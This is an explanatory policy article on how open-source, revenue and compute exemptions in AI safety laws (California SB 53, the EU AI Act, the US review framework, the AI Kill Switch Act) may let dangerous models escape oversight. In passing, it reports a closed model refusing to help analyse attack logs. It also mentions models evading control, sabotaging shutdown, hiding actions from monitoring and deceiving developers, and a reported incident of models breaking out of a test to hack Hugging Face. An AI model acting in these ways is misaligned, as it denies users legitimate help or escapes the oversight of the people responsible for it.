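# Whether exemptions for open-source and small AI developers let dangerous models escape oversight

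## What the exemptions are and when one counts as a loophole

Laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually exempt some developers from some or all of their requirements. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, place their heaviest duties on a small group of developers. A developer may be exempt from a duty because it publishes its model openly, earns too little, or trained the model with less computing power than the law specifies. Legislators write these exemptions to protect research, competition and start-ups. Critics answer that a model's danger depends on its capabilities, which its licence and its developer's finances do not measure.

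### Weights, openness and training compute

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer starts with arbitrary values, runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. AGORA's copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is a further, much cheaper round of training on selected data.

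Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send queries over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. To be open-source, a model must also have a licence that allows free use, study, change and sharing, and laws differ on what else must be public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples along the range: EleutherAI's Pythia is fully open, Meta's Llama 3.3 is open-weight, OpenAI's GPT-4 is available only through the company's interface, and Google's Gopher is fully closed. The difference between open-weight and open-source can affect who qualifies for an exemption, but it matters much less for preventing attacks, because an attacker who has the weights can ignore the licence.

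Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, for example, took ten million billion billion operations. Regulators became interested in compute because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance rises predictably with the compute, data and parameters that go into it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that existing laws use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for potential harm. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test.

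### The harms these laws aim at

Frontier laws, which are written for the most capable models, deal with catastrophes and leave biased or false answers to other rules. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

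Experts still disagree about how likely any of this is. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review, listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. Some experts thought such harms were decades away, while others thought they were possible within months. By then, AI companies had begun to worry about the results of their own tests. Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

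The statute also excludes information that people could already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and information already allow. Marginal risk is hard to express in a statute. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, at one stage counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that a robot's stabbing spree might then fall outside the law, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife.

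### What an exemption tests

Some exemptions depend on how a model is released. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Other exemptions depend on the company's size. SB 53, for example, reserves its fullest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Exemptions can also depend on compute. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25.

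Only the open-source clause reads like an exemption. The revenue and compute rules appear as thresholds in the definitions, but they have the same effect. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. Everyone below the value is exempt, even if the text doesn't use that word. Older laws also use thresholds. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve applies heightened scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

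Tests can also stack. A developer owes the fullest duties under SB 53 only if it is above both the compute line and the revenue line, so falling short on either is enough to escape them. (A low-revenue developer of a very large model still owes some lighter ones.)

None of these tests measures danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a threshold that matches their purpose, such as headcount or revenue to shield start-ups, or a model's test results to prevent misuse of particular capabilities. However, frontier laws usually have both purposes. A revenue test shields small firms directly, but it covers dangerous models only when high-revenue companies build them.

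### When an exemption becomes a loophole

An exemption is a loophole when a model poses the danger the law is meant to address and the exemption removes the duty meant to address that danger. An exemption that spares a harmless model is working as intended. A small model that produces fake intimate images does real harm, but its exemption from SB 53 is not a loophole because SB 53 does not address that harm. Excusing a developer only from listing the languages its model supports, an item in SB 53's transparency reports, would not be a loophole either, even if the model could help someone make biological weapons, because the list has no bearing on that danger.

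Pistillo and Villalobos use "loophole" more broadly, calling a training technique a potential legal loophole if it lets a developer raise a model's capabilities while staying under a compute threshold. Such a technique could create a loophole, but whether it has done so depends on what the resulting model can do.

Lawmakers left some gaps deliberately. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it aims to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. A critic of this gap has to show that the danger arrived sooner than lawmakers assumed, or that the burden they wanted to avoid was small. The remedy is new legislation.

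Other gaps open when technology changes and a threshold that was sensible when lawmakers set it no longer fits. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it unlikely that a model of GPT-4's size could cause a catastrophe, but "not unthinkable" that a 10^25 model would one day do so, as training data and model designs improved. A year later Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model showed that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen. The relevant evidence for such a gap is a series of test results for models below the threshold, and the remedy is a way to move or replace the threshold. SB 53 has a weak version of this remedy, since California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only send recommendations to the legislature.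 The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in its brief *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lacks "updateability".

Some loopholes allow deliberate evasion. A draft of SB 1047 exempted "derivative" models from most duties and defined them to include unmodified copies, without specifying that the copy had to belong to somebody else. A developer could have trained a model, copied the file to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. The Assembly committee made developers responsible for their copies too. The bill also covered evasion through corporate structure. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version, courts were to look past corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably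 arranged themselves to avoid liability.

Proving evasion requires evidence of conduct and intent, such as company records or accounts of how compute was allocated. A capable model just under a threshold is not proof, since every developer has reason to keep training costs down even without regulation. The remedy is also narrower than for the other gaps, because an anti-avoidance clause stops a company from disguising a model that belongs above the threshold but does not cover a dangerous model that is legitimately below it.

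### Misses and false alarms

A rule can err by leaving out a dangerous model, which is a miss, or by covering a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Every loophole is a miss. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of 100 models are dangerous and a legislature is choosing where to set a compute threshold.

| Line drawn at | Models covered | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 | 7 | 0 |
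| 10^26 FLOP | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 1 | 31 |

A threshold of 10^26 covers twelve models, six dangerous and six harmless, and misses the other four dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds three of those four, along with 25 more harmless models.

Moving the line cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. Each dangerous model it passes on the way down means one fewer miss, and each harmless model means one more false alarm. If D(t) of the ten dangerous models and H(t) harmless models lie above a line t, there are 10 − D(t) misses and H(t) false alarms. Neither D nor H can grow as t rises, so raising the line never reduces misses and never adds false alarms.

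How far to lower the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the example, moving from 10^26 to 10^25 avoids three misses but adds 25 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. That may seem likely, since these misses could kill large numbers of people, but it also depends on what the law requires of covered developers. If they only have to publish a short report, a legislature can set the threshold low. But a university laboratory that had to pay for annual outside audits might not train the model at all.

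A legislature can reduce both errors at once only by measuring something that tracks danger more closely than compute does. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and rate a model's tested capabilities as a better one. Estimates of the risk itself would be better still in principle, but they are too unreliable to depend on. Koessler and colleagues propose keeping compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. The developer of a harmless model caught by the filter would then face a round of tests rather than the full set of duties, though a dangerous model below the compute threshold would still go unexamined.

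Dangerous models that a rule misses are also harder to count than harmless models it covers. Covered developers produce paperwork, so a regulator can see how many harmless models it has burdened. Exempt developers may have no duty to test their models or report the results. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below its compute threshold. A lack of official reports about exempt models is therefore poor evidence that they are safe.

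### SB 1047 and the veto

The current argument over these exemptions took shape in 2024 around SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut down their models, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had no exemption for open release. Open-source developers objected especially to the shutdown duty, because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and the Assembly committee amended the duty to exclude copies outside the developer's control.

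An early version of SB 1047, which the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April 2024, covered models based on capability as well as training compute. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to any model, whatever its size, that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. It also eased the duties of a developer who could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in its model. Business groups called this provision a catch-22 because the developer had to make that judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The committee replied that a developer who could not make the judgment was free to train the model under safeguards.

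Both provisions were gone by June. The definition now rested on compute and a training cost above $100 million, and the Assembly committee had removed the exemption for models judged harmless, reasoning that the bill presumed all models of that size to be risky. The committee acknowledged that its compute threshold could be wrong in either direction, since a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day do harm and models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be "completely harmless". It wanted a state agency to be able to adjust the threshold from 2027.

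Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and computation instead of their actual risks. He argued that the bill could miss dangerous models, warning of a "false sense of security" and writing that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. He also complained of false alarms, since the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Finally, he faulted it for ignoring whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, but this concerns harms that SB 1047 was not written to prevent.

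Newsom's warning about small models was a forecast, and he named none that was dangerous by the bill's definition. The veto did not close the gap he described, because it left both large and small models outside the bill's duties. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes Wiener as calling the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

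Newsom then commissioned the study that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. They agreed with much of his objection. They considered generic tests of company size generally undesirable, because small firms can build influential and risky models, and they advised against using training compute alone. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which includes both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

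## Exemptions that depend on open release

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for open-source developers. Article 2(12) applies to AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 53(2) applies to the general-purpose models that many of those products run on.

Article 2(12) of the Act's 2024 text exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content. An open-source tool for sorting holiday photographs is therefore exempt, but the developer of an open-source program for ranking job applicants has the same obligations as a commercial rival, because the Act treats recruitment as high-risk. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, which have separate rules under the Act.

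### What Article 53 removes and what stays

The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep a technical file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

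Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the requirements to keep a technical file and give information to other companies. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54 makes a smaller concession by not requiring open-source providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

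Developers who release models openly must still provide a copyright policy and a training-data summary. According to *Recital 104* of the Act, an open release does not necessarily show what data they used or how they complied with copyright law.

The exception therefore assumes that publication can replace some of the paperwork. This is largely true for a company building a product, which can download the model and try it, but less true for a regulator. The weights do not show which dangerous abilities the developer tested for or what it found, and Article 53(2) does not require the developer to publish those results. A regulator could run its own tests on the public weights, but it would first need a reason to suspect that model.

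The exception ends when a model poses systemic risk. The provider then owes the technical file and the other documentation, along with additional safety duties, because under Recital 104 a model's transparency and open-source licence are not sufficient grounds for excusing the provider. Publishing the weights may make documentation unnecessary for a customer, but it does not show whether the model could help with a biological attack. If the model could, publication would also make that ability available to everyone.

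### An open model on each side of the line

DeepSeek's R1 qualifies for the exception. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use, and published the weights and a description of the architecture. DeepSeek says the base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Those figures imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The further training that turned the base model into R1 added comparatively little, so R1's total training compute is about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

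Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, almost four times the threshold. Both models came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. The table shows the duties that would then apply to each model, and to a closed model of R1's size for comparison. It draws on the list in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary of the Act by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

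| Duty | Closed model of R1's size | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical file for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
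| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Because R1 is open, DeepSeek does not have to prepare a technical file, provide information to other companies or appoint a representative. Openness does not change its safety testing duties, because a closed model of the same size would not have to be tested either. If R1 turned out to be dangerous, the lack of required tests would be due to the compute threshold, and removing the open-source exception would not make DeepSeek run them.

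The exception could still indirectly help a dangerous model escape oversight. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and the technical file is one place officials might find evidence for doing so. For an open model, they may have to ask the developer for test results it had no duty to record. This weakness is much smaller than the one critics of "open-source loopholes" usually have in mind.

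A model described as "open" may not qualify for the exception. Llama's licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat that kind of restriction as disqualifying. Meta therefore could not use the exception under this licence even for a model much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Switching to the MIT licence would not exempt the 405B model from any of the duties in the table.

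### The US review framework of August 2026

The American exemption works differently. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which AI companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The effort accelerated after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was adept at finding weaknesses in software, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews. Wang (2026) reported the next day, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the start date.

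Officials went through the framework with AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August, and people familiar with it then talked to reporters. Three news organisations described the exemption in three ways:

- The Wall Street Journal's story, by Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, said that the guidelines exempt open models made by US companies. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for testing before release.
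- Bloomberg's sources said that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing.
- POLITICO's story, by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, said that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, and made no distinction by country.

These accounts are compatible. If the framework covers only closed American models, as Ramkumar's sources said, it leaves out both American and Chinese open models. Bloomberg's sources may have been describing the part of the exemption that worried American companies. But all three stories rely on anonymous sources, and without the framework's text, nobody outside the programme can check how it defines an open model or whether it treats Chinese ones differently.

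The framework's text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and third-party evaluations. These promises are also voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, so the accord may lead to some outside evaluation of open models separately from the framework.

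The June programme continued. Senior officials discussed its pre-release tests at a White House meeting in mid-November, and participation was still voluntary, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' account of another Bloomberg report. By the start of December 2026, there was no public sign that the administration had dropped or narrowed the exemption for open models.

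### Why the American exemption has no ceiling

In the EU, a finding of systemic risk overrides the open-source exception. The reported American framework has no such override. A model goes to the government only if it is closed and state-of-the-art at hacking, which officials judge by classified benchmarks. An open model would therefore be exempt even if it matched the best closed models at hacking.

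A separate exemption for open models changes the outcome only for those with state-of-the-art ability, because the requirement of such ability already excludes the rest. Those are the open models the government would most want to test. POLITICO describes the exempt models as lower-cost software that does not yet offer the capabilities of the top American models. That may be accurate, but it does not justify the exemption.

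There are better arguments for exempting open models. The government has no practical way to make a Chinese company hand over an unreleased model, and a rule that tested only American open models would put them at a disadvantage. Officials can also download and test any open model once it is released, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. And because open models have so far trailed closed ones, tests on closed models give officials some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities in July.

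A warning of four to seven months is useful to people who defend computer networks. But it gives the government no say over the release, and testing a model afterwards is too late to prevent it, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. The comparison with Chinese developers also has limits. The US government cannot test a Chinese model before release, but an American company such as Nvidia could submit its open models as easily as OpenAI submits its closed ones.

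How much the exemption matters in practice depends on how voluntary the programme really is. Being exempt from a voluntary test removes no legal duty, but developers of closed models seem to treat the review as almost an obligation, and developers of open models are free of that pressure. Executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model, and OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration completed the framework.

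National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's approach at a security conference in August, saying that open models had a "tremendous role" to play and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. His second point is an argument against any mandatory rules. It does not justify testing closed models but not open ones in a programme that is already voluntary and flexible.

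### Laws that make no exception for openness

California's SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people modify or copy it, so it covers releasing weights as well as running a paid service. An open developer above the law's compute and revenue thresholds therefore has the same duties as a closed one.

Open-source advocates object that the same duties can be harder for open developers to meet, because a developer that has published its weights cannot control other people's copies. In Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, writers from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, claim that SB 1047 would have made open-source developers monitor and control what others did with their models. They say American developers learned from the bill and similar proposals that open release carried a regulatory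 risk their closed competitors did not face.

Whether the objection applies to SB 53 depends on the duty. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model no later than its release. An open developer can do both as easily as a closed one, because it still has the only copy of the model while testing it. The statute also requires developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against theft, but this duty does not extend to weights that are already public.

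Incident reporting suits open models less well. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents involving their models, but the developer of an open model may never hear about most of them. This makes the reports less informative but hardly adds to the developer's burden, since reporting the incidents it learns about takes no more work than it would for a closed model. SB 53 does not require anyone to monitor or switch off copies on other people's computers. The complaint about SB 1047 was stronger against early versions of that bill, before the Assembly committee narrowed its shutdown requirement.

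### The AI Kill Switch Act as a test

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill that would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down after release. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security would write rules requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts.

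The secretary could also order a company to take such steps after a "covered incident". This could be a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct its developer did not intend. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would have to carry out the order itself, since the bill would not give officials direct access to its servers. The scheme therefore depends on the company controlling the system.

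The bill does not mention open-source models as a class, and it exempts only personal, academic and non-commercial use by name. But its definitions affect open developers a great deal. A system counts only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company counts only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. What follows for an open-weight model depends on who is running it:

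- A developer that only publishes the weights is probably not covered. A court might decide that a download page is a "similar mechanism", but free downloads would not bring in $500 million.
- A developer that publishes the weights and also earns $500 million from hosting the model is covered. It can shut down its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.
- A cloud company that earns $500 million from hosting someone else's open model is covered as well, and can shut down the copies on its own machines.
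- Somebody who runs a downloaded copy on private hardware is not covered.

The objection is right for a developer that both publishes and hosts a model. The bill would require the developer to be able to shut down "such technology" and makes no exception for copies outside its control. Read literally, that requirement is impossible to meet, and violations of the rules could cost up to $2 million a day. A closed competitor with the same revenue and an equally dangerous model could comply with some extra engineering. Officials could soften this, since the secretary would have to consider how a model's weights are made available when updating the definitions each year, and any emergency order would have to be proportionate. But a company deciding whether to publish a model would have to guess what the secretary would do.

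The bill, perhaps unintentionally, exempts developers that only publish their models and don't host them. A dangerous model could circulate among many small hosts and private users without the law covering any of them. A company could in theory avoid the law by giving up hosting altogether, but few large firms would want to lose the revenue.

Congress could fix the unfairness by copying California's amendment and limiting the shutdown duty to copies the company controls. This would sacrifice very little safety, because no company can shut down copies it doesn't control. But the amended law would have almost no power over an open model once it was widely available. If lawmakers want to reduce the danger from open models in particular, they have to act before release, and the American review framework does not cover these models at that stage.

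In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises other objections to the bill. He doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and he fears that companies would do only what the rules required and stop competing on safety. Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to an incident in which OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. However, the published draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

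### Whether to review open models before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Bloomberg described the August exemption as a setback for him. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with developers who give theirs away, so it would gain if reviews slowed those competitors down. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong. If a review is meant to find out whether a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, it is as relevant to a model the attacker would download as to one they would rent.

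The harder disagreement is about what should happen when a model fails a review. The developer of a closed model can still release it after adding filters on its servers and restricting who may use the riskiest functions. An open developer cannot rely on those measures, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards. It may have to retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private. The same review would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones. People who share Amodei's view can argue that this reflects a real difference in risk, while opponents can argue that a mandatory review would amount to a ban on the most capable open models.

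Many technology companies oppose anything like a ban on open models. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter on X signed by two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. The letter told lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", as quoted in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It also warned that blanket restrictions could weaken competition and leave critical technology with only a few providers, according to Townhall's *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion column that agrees with the letter. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia, for one, sells chips used to train and run open models.

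The quoted part of the letter objects to premature or blanket restrictions. A requirement to test the few most capable models before release is neither on its face, although it could become a restriction if the government can block a release. The letter and Amodei's proposal therefore conflict less over testing than over whether the government should have that power.

The Townhall column also argues that open models improve security. After a cyberattack, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. A closed model refused because of its safety rules, so the security team used an open model and reconstructed the intrusion within hours, without sending sensitive data to another company. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from capable open models, but it has little bearing on testing before release, since a model that had gone through a government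 review would have done the same job.

Some members of Congress want to promote American open models and scrutinise Chinese ones. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to using American open models. The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries for risks including weak safeguards against misuse and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September.

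The bill would not exempt anyone from a safety duty, but it would determine whose models are examined closely. According to Evans's office, the risk assessments would cover only foreign models, while American models would be compared on matters such as cost and performance. Global Times accuses the bill of double standards. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, and there are good reasons to worry about Chinese models in particular, such as censorship and the handling of Americans' data. But the risk of weapons assistance also applies to American open models, which anyone in the world can download and whose help with a pathogen would be just as dangerous.

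Others want both more American open models and more testing. Hedlin argues that the most capable open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and that the US should prioritize developing safer ones. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs calls for more American open models. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it to those that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

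This proposal would give some open models the pre-release test that the August framework omits, and it addresses the complaint that testing only discourages openness. But it would cover only companies that want the antitrust protection. A start-up that doesn't want it could still publish an untested model, and so could any developer in China.

Congress had not settled the matter by December 2026. The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It would also override state laws such as SB 53. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it after her party won both houses in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech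 Policy Roundup*. Her new version would override only less strict state laws, so California could still apply SB 53 to open developers wherever its rules were stricter.

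## Exemptions that depend on company size, including shell companies

California's SB 53 applies equally to open and closed developers, but it places much lighter duties on companies with lower revenue. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The fullest duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

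### What a developer below the revenue line still owes

A frontier developer with lower revenue is partly covered. The table lists the main duties in AGORA's copy of the statute.

| Rule | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
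| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety reports | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

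The report that smaller developers must publish gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It contains nothing about danger, so a start-up could publish one for a model that helps people make biological weapons, without ever having tested for that ability. A large developer must explain how it looks for such abilities and then do what it said it would.

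The duties that SB 53 does place on smaller developers are hard to enforce because its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The Attorney General might try to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, which SB 53 does not mention. Employees have a clearer remedy, since safety staff at any frontier developer can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and a court can make the company pay their legal fees.

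A low-revenue laboratory with no product has the fewest duties under the law. A developer must provide the basic report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to somebody else. A laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own researchers therefore doesn't have to provide that report, and if its revenue is low, it doesn't have to provide summaries of internal risks either. The state would normally learn about the model only after a critical safety incident, and most of the incidents listed in the statute involve people who have been hurt or catastrophic harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which the laboratory must report even if no harm follows.

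### How the line reached $500 million

Legislators originally set the threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the increase to $500 million among several amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Others removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, leaving only the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations.

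A company with $300 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the old threshold but is not one under the new threshold of $500 million. The committee's account suggests that the new figure came out of negotiation. It could still be reasonable, but its origin is a reason not to read it as an estimate of where danger begins.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated an amendment that replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold, the National Law Review reports. As a result, a laboratory that spends heavily on training but sells nothing has only the lighter duties, instead of the full duties it would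 have had under the original version.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The table compares the three laws, using Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 |
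| Compute line | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line for large developers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

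(Law firms disagree about one cell. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's cap as $1 million per violation and mentions no higher figure for repeats.)

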